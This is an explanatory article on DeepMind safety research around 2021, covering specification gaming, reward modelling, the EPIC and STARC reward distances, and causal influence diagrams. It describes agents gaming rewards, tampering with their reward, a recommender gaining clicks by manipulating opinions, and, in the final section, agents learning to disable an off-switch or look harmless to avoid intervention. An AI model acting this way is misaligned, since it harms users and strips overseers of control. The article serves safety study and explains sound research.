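# The DeepMind Safety Research blog in 2021: reward functions, agent incentives and language agents

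## The blog and its subject before 2021

Safety researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind use the DeepMind Safety Research blog, hosted on the blogging platform Medium, to explain their papers to readers outside the company. DeepMind started in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and it became famous for programs that learned to play Atari video games and Go. Its safety researchers study how a system that learns well can still do something its builders never wanted, and what the builders could do about it. They opened the blog in September 2018, and until 2021 it mainly covered agents that act one step at a time, mostly in small simulated environments. In 2021 the blog published more of this work, and some of the same researchers also argued that systems that only write text need safety work of their own.

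### How the blog works

Victoria Krakovna, a member of DeepMind's safety team, announced the blog's launch on 27 September 2018 in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018), which she posted under her forum name, Vika. The announcement appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site where AI risk has long been a topic, and on its sister site for specialists, the Alignment Forum. It is a few lines long and mostly quotes the blog's first post, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini. Ortega led DeepMind's Safety Analysis Team, according to his website.

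The researchers write about their own papers. Some posts cover a single paper, while others cover a couple of years of work, as the 2021 progress report on causal influence diagrams did (these are graphs for working out what an agent has an incentive to do). The posts use diagrams and toy examples instead of proofs, so anyone who wants exact conditions or experimental details has to go to the paper. Papers also change after people have started reading them, so a post is best read as a record of what its writers thought at the time. In the 2021 progress report, the researchers warned readers that several central terms had new names since the earlier drafts, and that their paper on reward tampering was by then quite different from its preprints.

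Outside readers commented on the cross-posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Under the progress report, one reader who could not find the answer in the paper asked whether a class of games described in the report always has a certain kind of stable solution. The researchers replied that such a solution always exists if players may randomise over whole strategies, but may not if they must randomise each decision separately. Another commenter pointed them to related statistical work, some of which was relevant to a different project of theirs.

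### The boat that would not race

Most of the blog's early material is about reinforcement learning (RL), which means training an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A typical failure of this method is that the agent collects a lot of reward without doing what its designers intended. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described an agent that had learned to play the video game CoastRunners. Human players see the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same few targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the agent still outscored human players on average.

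At each step $t$ the agent is in some state $s_t$ (the position of the boat, say, and of the targets), takes an action $a_t$, and arrives in a new state $s_{t+1}$. The reward function $R$ is the rule that gives a number to each such step. The agent's policy, $\pi$, is the rule by which it chooses its action in each situation. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

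where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a game lasts 300 steps, each target is worth 10 points, crossing the finishing line is worth 100, and rewards are not discounted. A boat that races hits ten targets and finishes on the last step, for 200 points. A boat that circles in the lagoon hits three targets every 20 steps, for a total of 45 targets and 450 points. Regret is the amount by which a policy's reward falls short of the best policy's. If no policy beats circling, racing has a regret of 250. But if points are given only for what the designer cared about, with 100 for finishing, racing scores 100 and has no regret, while circling scores 0 and has a regret of 100.

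The fault here is a misspecification, a gap between what a system's designer intended and what the designer implemented. In this case the gap is in the objective, but it can also be in the training data or the training process. The learning algorithm is working correctly, and a better one would find the lagoon sooner. Raising the bonus for finishing to more than 350 points would be an easy fix, because racing would then score highest. But a designer can only work out that figure after learning about the lagoon, and a complicated environment may have many similar loopholes.

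### Specification, robustness and assurance

Ortega and Maini's opening post divided technical safety into three areas. Specification means defining what the system is for, and the circling boat has a problem of this kind. Robustness means designing the system to withstand disturbances, such as conditions absent from its training or an adversary's deliberate interference. A boat that learned to race in calm water and capsizes in the first storm lacks robustness. Assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling the system before and during operation, so that people can notice either problem in time and stop the boat.

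The post's most useful distinction is probably between three kinds of specification. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which may be hard to put into words. The design specification is what the designer builds in, such as the reward function. The revealed specification is the objective that best describes how the system behaves when it runs. In the boat example, these are "win the race", "points for targets" and "stay in the lagoon". A gap between the ideal and design specifications is the designer's mistake. A gap between the design and revealed specifications can arise even if the design specification is perfect, because the agent may have learned something other than what the reward was meant to teach.

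Part of this scheme is older than the blog. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which Ortega and Krakovna co-authored, had already sorted safety problems into specification and robustness. A gridworld is a small simulated world of square tiles in which an agent moves one tile at a time. Leike and colleagues built a set of them, each isolating one problem, such as an agent that might resist interruption, behave differently when its supervisor is absent, or do damage on the way to its goal. One of them reduces the boat race to a ring of tiles, where an agent can collect points by moving back and forth instead of going round.

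Each of these toy environments has a reward function, which the agent sees, and a performance function, which it does not see and which measures the behaviour the researchers want. In specification problems the two functions differ, so an agent can earn full reward and still perform badly. In robustness problems they match, but the agent can still do badly because the environment is risky, changed or hostile. Leike and colleagues tested two deep RL agents that were strong at the time, A2C and Rainbow, and neither performed satisfactorily. The failures on specification problems show fairly little, because an agent has no reason to optimise a performance function it never sees and is almost certain to fail. The experiment does make the problem precise and measurable, and later researchers can test remedies on the same environments.

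Others took up the three-way division as a way to organise the subject. The organisers of the *Safe Machine Learning* workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, sorted their topics under the same headings and credited Ortega and his co-authors. DeepMind used the terms again on its web page about safety, *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful*. CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, used them to introduce AI safety to policymakers. Ortega and Maini had offered the division only as "a useful categorisation for ongoing and future research" and expected their views to change.

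### Learning the reward from people

A gridworld has a hidden performance function because a researcher wrote one, but nobody can write one for most things people want from a machine. DeepMind's researchers published their main answer to this problem in November 2018. It was a research agenda built on reward modelling, which means learning a reward function from people and then training the agent on it.

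In its simplest version the procedure is a loop. The agent acts, at first more or less at random. A person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model $\hat R$, learns to assign rewards that agree with such choices, usually by treating the probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

$$P(1 \succ 2)=\frac{e^{\hat R(1)}}{e^{\hat R(1)}+e^{\hat R(2)}},$$

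where $\hat R(1)$ is the total reward that the model gives to the first clip. If the model gives 2 to a clip of a boat heading down the course and 0 to a clip of one circling, it predicts that the person will prefer the first about 88% of the time. RL then trains the policy on the model's rewards, the new policy produces new clips, and the person judges again. Someone who had never heard of the lagoon would see the boat going round in it and mark it down.

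The approach assumes that judging behaviour is easier than producing it or writing down a rule for it, which is plausible for a boat race. The approach also leaves the agent free to surprise its user, which a system that merely copies people cannot do so easily. The hope was that agents would find solutions no person had thought of without exploiting bugs in a simulator, and the agenda argued that an agent can tell such solutions from exploits only by understanding what its user intends.

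The assumption fails when the work is too long or too technical for a person to judge. For such work, the agenda proposed recursion, in which agents already trained by reward modelling help the person evaluate the next one. One example was an agent that writes a fantasy novel. No user can read thousands of drafts, but assistants could summarise the plot or check the grammar. The agenda therefore included text in 2018, but only as a thought experiment. The working demonstrations of learning from human comparisons mostly used Atari games and simulated robots.

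Reward modelling can go wrong in two obvious ways, and the blog's researchers worked on both. First, the learned reward may be inaccurate, and training will then tend to steer the policy towards situations where the reward is too high. EPIC, a distance between reward functions, addresses the problem of telling a good reward model from a bad one. Second, the agent may interfere with the source of the reward. In an earlier post, Tom Everitt, Ramana Kumar and Marcus Hutter examined this problem with a gridworld in which the agent could alter the definition of its own reward. Their remedy was to have the agent rate every plan by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing from a plan to change that function.

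### The posts of 2021

At least four posts date from 2021. Papers, press coverage and cross-posts confirm their subjects and most of their authors, but only the papers have firm dates, and a post can appear long after its paper.

- **What causes an agent's behaviour.** The paper, by Grégoire Déletang and colleagues, dates from 5 March 2021. The blog's version appears to be the post "What mechanisms drive agent behaviour?".
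- **Language agents.** Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, set out the case for safety work on systems that produce only text. The paper dates from 26 March 2021, and the other four authors are Laura Weidinger, Iason Gabriel, Vladimir Mikulik and Geoffrey Irving.
- **Comparing reward functions.** Adam Gleave and co-authors from DeepMind, Berkeley and OpenAI first released the EPIC paper in June 2020 and presented it at ICLR in 2021. Analytics India Magazine's *An “EPIC” Way To Evaluate Reward Functions In Reinforcement Learning* reproduces a diagram and credits it to DeepMind Safety Research.
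- **Causal influence diagrams.** Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey, Lewis Hammond, James Fox, Eric Langlois and Shane Legg wrote the progress report, which covers papers from two of that year's conferences, AAAI and AAMAS.

Everitt is an author of both the causal influence diagram report and the language agents paper, which suggests that the language work did not come from a separate group. By then, OpenAI's 2020 release of GPT-3 had made large language models hard to ignore. But three of the four posts are about the older kind of agent, and the paper on what causes agents' behaviour is a good example of that work.

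Déletang and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, took six questions that an analyst might ask about an agent, such as whether it relies on memory, and showed in gridworlds that observation alone could answer none of them. In one case the agent is in a small maze with a reward pill on the left or the right, and the floor is either grass or sand. The floor and the side of the pill go together; say that grass always means left. The agent collects the pill every time. It may be heading for the pill, or it may have learned "grass, turn left; sand, turn right" and pay no attention to the pill at all. Both policies produce identical recordings, so a million more recordings would not help. The analyst has to break the link by placing the pill without regard to the floor. In the notation of causal inference, $do(R=\text{left})$ means that the analyst put the pill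 on the left, as opposed to finding it there, and the quantity of interest is

$$P(T=\text{left}\mid do(R=\text{left}))=\sum_{f}P(T=\text{left}\mid R=\text{left},F=f)\,P(F=f),$$

where $T$ is the turn that the agent takes and $F$ is the floor. With grass and sand equally common, an agent that seeks the pill scores 1 and an agent that reads the floor scores ½. The sum also makes plain why watching failed: it needs the agent's behaviour when the pill is on the left and the floor is sand, and that combination never occurred.

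The boat's designer rewarded the wrong thing. In the maze the reward is right, since the agent should collect the pill, but the agent can still learn to follow the floor if grass and sand always predicted where the pill was during training. The misspecification is then in the data. It would show up as a robustness failure once the floor changed, and only the kind of work that Ortega and Maini classed as assurance would catch it earlier. The experiment requires a world that the analyst can rearrange and rerun at will, which is easy in a gridworld and much harder almost anywhere else. The analyst also has to guess what to test. Moving the pill is enough to show that the agent is not following it, but to find out that the agent follows the floor instead, the analyst has to think of changing the floor too.

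## Measuring how far apart two reward functions are

A reward model can produce the right behaviour in testing for reasons that will not hold elsewhere, as did the agent that read the floor of its maze. The usual check is to train a policy on the learned reward and watch what the policy does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this check can miss the problem. They proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance that compares two reward functions directly, without any training.

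### What a trained policy can hide

If a reward function matches what the user wants but the learning algorithm fails to optimise it, the trained policy does badly and the researcher may well blame the reward.

A bad reward function can also produce good behavior in testing. Suppose an agent can reach three states, and its user likes A best, then B, then C. The learned reward function ranks A first but puts C above B. In testing, the agent goes to A. After deployment, something blocks the way to A, and the agent goes to C instead of B. More testing in the original environment would not have exposed the mistake, because A was always available there.

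Anyone who could compare the learned reward with the true one would see that B and C had swapped places. The difficulty is that reward functions with very different numbers can give an agent exactly the same incentives. Doubling every reward makes no difference to which policy is best, and neither does potential shaping. To shape a reward, a designer picks a function $\Phi$ (the potential) that assigns a number to every state, and adds

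$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. Designers do this to speed up learning, for instance by giving a boat some credit whenever it gets nearer the finishing line. The agent collects potential on entering a state and pays it back on leaving. Over a long run everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started, so no policy gains on any other. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that any other kind of addition can change the best policy in some environment.

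Gleave and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus some potential shaping. A useful distance should be zero for any such pair.

### How EPIC works

EPIC first puts each reward function into a canonical form, which is the same for all shaped versions of a reward:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

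Here $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are two states and an action, drawn independently from fixed distributions. The formula adjusts each reward using the average reward for leaving $s'$, the average for leaving $s$, and the average overall. Raising $\Phi(s)$ by 1 lowers every reward for leaving $s$, and therefore their average, by 1, so subtracting the average undoes the change. The $s'$ term cancels the other half of the shaping in the same way.

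The second step is to draw transitions from a coverage distribution, which the researcher chooses, and compute the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards. The distance is

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant doesn't change its correlation with another, so it doesn't change the distance between them. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

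A world with two states, $x$ and $y$, and one action illustrates this. Let $\gamma=0.9$, let all the distributions be uniform, and let the reward be 1 for arriving in $y$ and 0 otherwise. Let the shaping potential be $\Phi(x)=0$ and $\Phi(y)=10$.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ to $x$ | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| $x$ to $y$ | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| $y$ to $x$ | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
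| $y$ to $y$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The raw columns have a correlation of 0.71, which would give a distance of 0.38 between the two rewards. In the shaped reward, the average for leaving $x$ is 5, the average for leaving $y$ is −5 and the overall average is 0. The canonical value for the step from $x$ to $y$ is therefore $10+0.9(-5)-5-0=0.5$, the same as for the original reward. The canonical values in the other three rows also match, so the EPIC distance is 0.

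These are two different functions at distance zero, which a metric does not allow. EPIC is therefore a pseudometric, which drops that requirement but keeps the others, including the triangle inequality. Because of this inequality, if the true reward is expensive to query, a researcher can build a stand-in within a distance $\epsilon$ of it and compare every learned reward with the stand-in, adding at most $\epsilon$ to the distance.

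The main theorem connects the distance to regret. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the best policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$. Then the regret, measured by $R_A$, of following $\pi_B$ is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B),$$

where $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the typical size of the rewards. The condition is on coverage. No transition may be more than $K$ times as likely under either policy, at any time step, as it is under the coverage distribution. If the policies go somewhere that the coverage distribution never does, no finite $K$ exists and the guarantee is void.

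The bound is loose. With $\gamma=0.9$, the factor $16/(1-\gamma)$ is 160, while an agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 can lose at most 10 in total. For most rewards, the bound will be informative only at very small distances. It is appealing because it holds for any environment dynamics that meet the coverage condition, including untested ones.

### Cliffs, mazes and a mirage

Gleave and colleagues first tried EPIC on hand-written reward functions. Two of them, Path and Cliff, have the same best policy in a three-by-three gridworld where every move succeeds, so training a policy there could not distinguish them, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. The difference matters when the floor is slippery, because the best route under Cliff then goes along the top row, taking a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of a fall with a penalty of 4.

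There was no established alternative to EPIC, so the researchers built two for comparison. Episode Return Correlation (ERC) correlates the total rewards of whole episodes. Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) searches all the equivalent versions of one reward for the one closest to the other reward. In a task where the agent moves along a line, both methods assigned a distance of more than 0.5 to a pair of equivalent rewards, while EPIC's distance was within 0.001 of zero. NPEC took 31 hours, EPIC took less than two, and a coarse EPIC estimate took 17 seconds. Analytics India Magazine repeated a claim that EPIC is 1,000 times faster than the alternatives. On these timings, EPIC was at least 15 times faster than NPEC at full precision and about 6,500 times faster with the coarse estimate, so the speedup depends a lot on how much error one accepts.

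The more important experiment used learned rewards in PointMaze, where an agent has to get round a wall to a goal. The researchers learned one reward from numerical labels, one from comparisons between trajectories, and two from demonstrations, using two versions of a method called AIRL. They measured each reward's distance from the true one in the training maze, using transitions from a random policy, an expert or a mixture of the two. Then they trained new policies on each reward in that maze and in a test maze with the wall moved. Returns are calculated with the true reward, and values closer to zero are better.

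| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
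| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned rewards, those with a small distance also gave good returns in both mazes. AIRL also trains a policy alongside each reward, and those policies scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the training maze, so both AIRL rewards would have seemed acceptable if judged by them. But the four rewards fall into a good pair and a bad pair, so they give little evidence of how well EPIC ranks rewards of similar quality. The comparison-based reward produced a better test return than the true reward, which suggests that the returns contain a fair amount of training noise.

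Mirage is a reward that the researchers designed to break their own method. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot, far from the agent and on the other side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the true goal. A random policy rarely gets there and an expert almost never does, so when either policy provides the coverage, Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any learned reward does. A policy trained on Mirage performs terribly. The mixture reaches the spot often enough to give a distance of 0.397. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, and note that any test that treats the reward as a black box has the same limitation. A researcher who doesn't know where the rewards differ can't be sure that the coverage is broad enough.

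### Regret compared with what?

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, objected to EPIC's theoretical guarantees. Gleave is one of the co-authors. They argue that the size of a loss means little until one knows how much reward was there to win or lose. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under $R_1$, and $J_2(\pi)$ for its total under $R_2$. They call a distance $d$ sound if some constant $U$ guarantees that

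$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

whenever $J_2(\pi_2)\ge J_2(\pi_1)$. In words, if someone switches from one policy to another because $R_2$ rates it at least as highly, the loss under $R_1$ must be a small share of the available range whenever the distance is small. They prove that EPIC is not sound, in any environment. They also prove that the bound in the EPIC paper is correct, and even generalise it.

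An invented example shows how both can be true. An agent has two buttons, where *a* always takes it to the left room and *b* always takes it to the right room. The true reward gives 1 for pressing *a* and landing on the left, while the learned reward gives 1 for pressing *b* and landing on the right. Both also assign 100 to pressing *a* and landing on the right, which never happens. With uniform distributions, this shared 100 dominates the comparison, and the EPIC distance is only 0.008. But a policy trained on the learned reward always presses *b* and gets no true reward. With $\gamma=0.9$, its regret is 10, the largest possible return. The original bound still holds because the 100 also inflates $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$, raising the bound above 500.

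EPIC can also overstate the difference between two reward functions. The true reward and a copy without the 100 rank all policies identically, because no policy can ever collect the 100, yet their EPIC distance is 0.81. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives no lower bound on worst-case regret, which means that a large distance does not imply that any policy would lose much.

Leaving impossible transitions out of the coverage distribution, as Gleave and colleagues advise, would fix the first of these cases but not the problem in general. When an action can lead to several states by chance, only its average reward affects how well a policy does, and EPIC's canonical form does not average over the states that actions actually lead to.

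STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances that first convert each reward function to a canonical form. This removes shaping and replaces each reward with its average over the action's actual outcomes, so rewards for impossible outcomes have no effect. STARC then divides each canonical reward function by a measure of its size and takes the distance between the results. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance gives an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, and that any other distance that gives both bounds can differ from STARC only by constant factors.

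A drawback of STARC is that it needs the environment's dynamics, or at least samples from them. EPIC leaves them out so that a single distance can apply even to environments that do not exist yet. Skalse and colleagues do not see STARC's requirement as a serious limitation, since a researcher can use the dynamics of whichever environment matters. Their argument holds if the researcher has access to that environment, which is not always true of deployment.

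In experiments, STARC tracked regret moderately better than EPIC. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the most comparable version of STARC. STARC was harder to estimate in a continuous robot-arm task. The estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when it should have been 0, compared with 1.38 for a random reward. The estimates ranked the two rewards correctly, but their exact values are not very informative.

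### Robots kept the distance, language models did not

Later researchers have mostly used EPIC for robots and simulated control. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) uses the distance as a training objective. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it to check reward models that judge images, and finds that fine-tuning brings them closer to the true reward.

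*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a less favorable result. It compares systems in which a language model writes reward code for a robot, sees how well the trained policy does, and revises the code. The generated rewards were much closer to the benchmark's own reward than random ones were, with distances of about 0.2 to 0.3 against 0.65 on one set of tasks. But closeness did not predict how well the trained policies scored, with correlations of −0.08 and +0.08 on two sets of tasks. This may be partly because the transitions all came from competent policies, the same narrow kind of coverage that hid Mirage. A reward can also be easier to learn from than the benchmark's own without resembling it closely.

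For language models, the standard measure is ranking accuracy: the share of human-labelled comparisons in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) write in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a main reason for its popularity is that it needs only the labels. EPIC needs a reward function to compare against, and nobody has the true one for a good essay or a tactful reply. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends distances like EPIC where datasets contain true rewards. EPIC's ability to ignore shaping would also matter less for language models. They usually get one reward for a complete answer, so there are no intermediate steps for shaping to move reward between.

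How well ranking accuracy predicts a language model's results depends on how one uses the reward model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models on best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers (here 16) and the reward model picks one. The correlation between benchmark score and results was 0.87. The team then used 17 reward models for RL training. Those with very low scores produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced about equally good ones. Some of the top scorers did badly because they came from a different line of models than the policy they were training. The resulting advice is to copy a good reward model's recipe and rebuild it on one's own base model.

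Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a theory of why accuracy falls short. A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give nearly the same score to all the answers that the policy is likely to write, which leaves training with almost no signal. They prove a lower bound on training time that grows as the variance of those scores shrinks, in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. In an experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, they reduced the variance of a perfectly accurate reward without changing its rankings, and less accurate reward models beat it. Variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true reward after one pass through the data, and variance combined with accuracy reached 0.94. The result concerns speed over a short run. With longer training, an inaccurate reward model tends to stop improving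 the policy or make it worse.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes what looks like the same effect in a small diagnostic. A judge with 8 billion parameters was accurate but gave almost constant rewards within each group of answers. The strongest policy came from training with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge whose scores varied more.

These findings challenge the premise of EPIC as well as the use of accuracy. Gleave and colleagues wanted to separate the quality of a reward from the success of training on it. An EPIC distance of zero guarantees that two rewards have the same best policies, but not that a learning algorithm will reach them equally fast from a given starting point. Shang and colleagues also prove that some errors in a reward help training. If a policy often writes mediocre answers and rarely writes excellent ones, rewarding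 the mediocre answers correctly can keep it writing them for a very long time, and scoring them too low speeds up its progress. Shang and colleagues built versions of ranking accuracy that weight each error by the harm it does in training. These usually predicted results better, though the correlation was still sometimes weak.

The most direct test so far is probably in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, where Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges to choose the better of two stories. Judges that reasoned in writing before answering were more accurate at every size, but answer-only judges trained better policies in seven of eight matched settings. In one comparison, the policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the policy trained with an answer-only judge peaked at 961. The ratings come from a larger answer-only judge trained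 in the same way as the answer-only judges being tested, so it may share their biases. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

Some researchers are trying to fix the measurement instead. *R-Align* (2026) adds a check on whether the judge's reasoning is sound, which raised the correlation with training results from 0.37 to 0.95 on one benchmark. However, the judges' plain accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, so differences in accuracy could hardly have predicted much.

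## Reading an agent's incentives from a causal diagram

EPIC compares the numbers in two reward functions and deliberately leaves out how the environment works. But whether an agent would gain from disabling its off-switch or changing its users' opinions depends on what its actions can affect and which of those effects influence its reward. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes two years of work on this question. The researchers draw a diagram of the causes and effects around an agent and infer its incentives from the diagram, often without knowing any numerical values.

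### The diagram and four incentives

A causal influence diagram (CID) has three kinds of node. Square decision nodes represent the agent's choices, diamond utility nodes represent what it tries to maximise, and round chance nodes represent everything else that matters. A solid arrow means one variable may directly influence another. A dotted arrow from a variable to a decision, called an information link, means the agent knows that variable when it chooses.

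The post's example has a single step. The agent is in state $S_1$, takes action $A_1$, arrives in state $S_2$ and receives reward $R_2$. In the boat race, these could be the boat's position, the direction it steers, its next position and the points it gets there. Solid arrows run from $S_1$ and $A_1$ to $S_2$, and from $S_2$ to $R_2$. An information link runs from $S_1$ to $A_1$, because the agent can see where it is before it steers.

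*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines four concepts for a diagram with one decision and gives a test for each that uses only the arrows.

| Concept | What it means for a variable $X$ | Test in the diagram | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent can earn more if it observes $X$ before deciding | $X$ is not downstream of the decision, and it carries information about a utility the decision can affect, beyond what the decision and the agent's other observations provide | $S_1$ |
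| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, some change to $X$ would change the decision | A directed path runs from $X$ to the decision, after deleting useless information links | $S_1$ |
| Value of control | The agent could earn more if it could also set $X$ directly | A directed path runs from $X$ to a utility, after the same deletion | $S_1$, $S_2$, $R_2$ |
| Instrumental control incentive | The agent can influence $X$, and gains reward by doing so | A directed path runs from the decision to a utility and includes $X$ | $S_2$, $R_2$ |

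An information link is useless if the observation has no value of information. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of a man deciding whether to water his lawn. The weather forecast helps him decide, but knowing whether the newspaper has arrived does not. The formal test, d-separation, accounts for information travelling against the arrows, as when wet ground is evidence of rain, even though influence travels only along them.

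The instrumental control incentive is the most important of the four for safety, and its definition is the least obvious. Let $X_d$ be the value that $X$ would take if the agent chose $d$ instead of its actual decision. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the total utility if $X$ took that value while the agent's actual decision had all its other effects. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some possible observation $o$ and some alternative $d$ for which

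$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid o]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid o].$$

Suppose the boat steers towards a target. It would earn fewer points if its next position were instead the one it would have reached by steering away, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on its next position. It has no such incentive on its starting position because it can't control that position, even though doing so would also be useful.

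All four tests are sound and complete. Soundness means that if a diagram fails the test, no choice of probabilities and rewards can produce the incentive. Completeness means that if it passes, at least one choice does, so nobody could rule out the incentive from the arrows alone. The completeness proof for the instrumental control incentive is short. Suppose the agent chooses 0 or 1, its choice is copied along the path through $X$ to the utility, and everything else is zero. The best choice is 1, and giving $X$ the value it would have had under the choice 0 lowers the utility from 1 to 0.

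A diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but can only show that one is possible, because an arrow means that one thing may influence another, and the actual influence could be tiny or zero. Carey's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), notes that nobody has established how often an incentive exists when the diagram allows one. The tests also don't measure how strong an incentive is.

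Response incentives are useful for questions of fairness. One example in the thesis is a system that predicts students' grades and has access to their gender and high school. In the example, race affects which school a student attends, and gender doesn't help predict grades. An optimal predictor can ignore gender, but the diagram allows a response incentive on race, through the school. Removing the system's access to the school removes the incentive.

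### A recommender that gains by changing opinions

A social media recommender chooses which posts to show, and its utility is the number of clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by influencing the user's opinions. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the incentives paper, suggests that more emotional users may be easier to predict, so a recommender could get more clicks by making people emotional.

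The user's original opinions have value of information because they help predict clicks. If the recommender has a model of those opinions, it also has a response incentive on them. It could benefit from controlling them, but it has no instrumental control incentive on them because they come before its decision. The influenced opinions are on a path from the posts to the clicks, so the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on them.

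The posts will always influence opinions to some extent, but the designer can change the objective. Carey and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks it would get if the user still held their original opinions. The influenced opinions then have no path to the utility, so the recommender has no incentive to control them. It still has an incentive to obtain these hypothetical clicks, so it looks for posts that the user would like.

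This design is hard to build because nobody can observe hypothetical clicks. One suggestion in the paper is to train the click predictor on data from users who each saw only one post. A commenter on a later critique pointed out that this would leave much less data to learn from and might make the recommendations a lot worse.

### Agents that people can interrupt

An agent may also learn to resist people who override its actions. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) found that this depends on the learning algorithm. They extended the usual RL setting with a function $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, the probability that action $a$ actually happens in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. This covers both a supervisor who freezes the agent and one who inspects its policy and intervenes if something looks dangerous. An agent could avoid such interventions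 by changing its surroundings, for instance by disabling an off-switch, or by adopting a policy that looks harmless.

Three of the four algorithms they studied learn a table of values $Q(s,a)$, which estimate the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they update the table by

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $r$ the reward and $s'$ the next state. The algorithms differ in the next action, $a'$, that they plug into this formula.

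Q-learning updates its value estimates using the next action with the highest estimated value. Suppose a corridor leads to a reward, but a supervisor sometimes freezes the agent there. Q-learning values the corridor as though the agent will always reach the reward. Interruptions don't lower this estimate, so the agent has no incentive to take a detour to disable the supervisor's switch. Virtual SARSA draws the next action, $a'$, from the agent's own policy, again as if nobody would intervene, and learns the same behaviour.

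Empirical SARSA uses the action that actually happens next, including any interruption. This lowers the corridor's value, so it becomes worthwhile to disable the switch first. But when the agent chooses its current action, it still compares actions as if each would be carried out, so it has no incentive to choose one that only looks harmless.

Black-box optimisation, such as evolution strategies, tries many policies without using a table and keeps those with the highest total reward. A policy raises that total if it prevents an intervention, whether by disabling the switch or by hiding what it would do.

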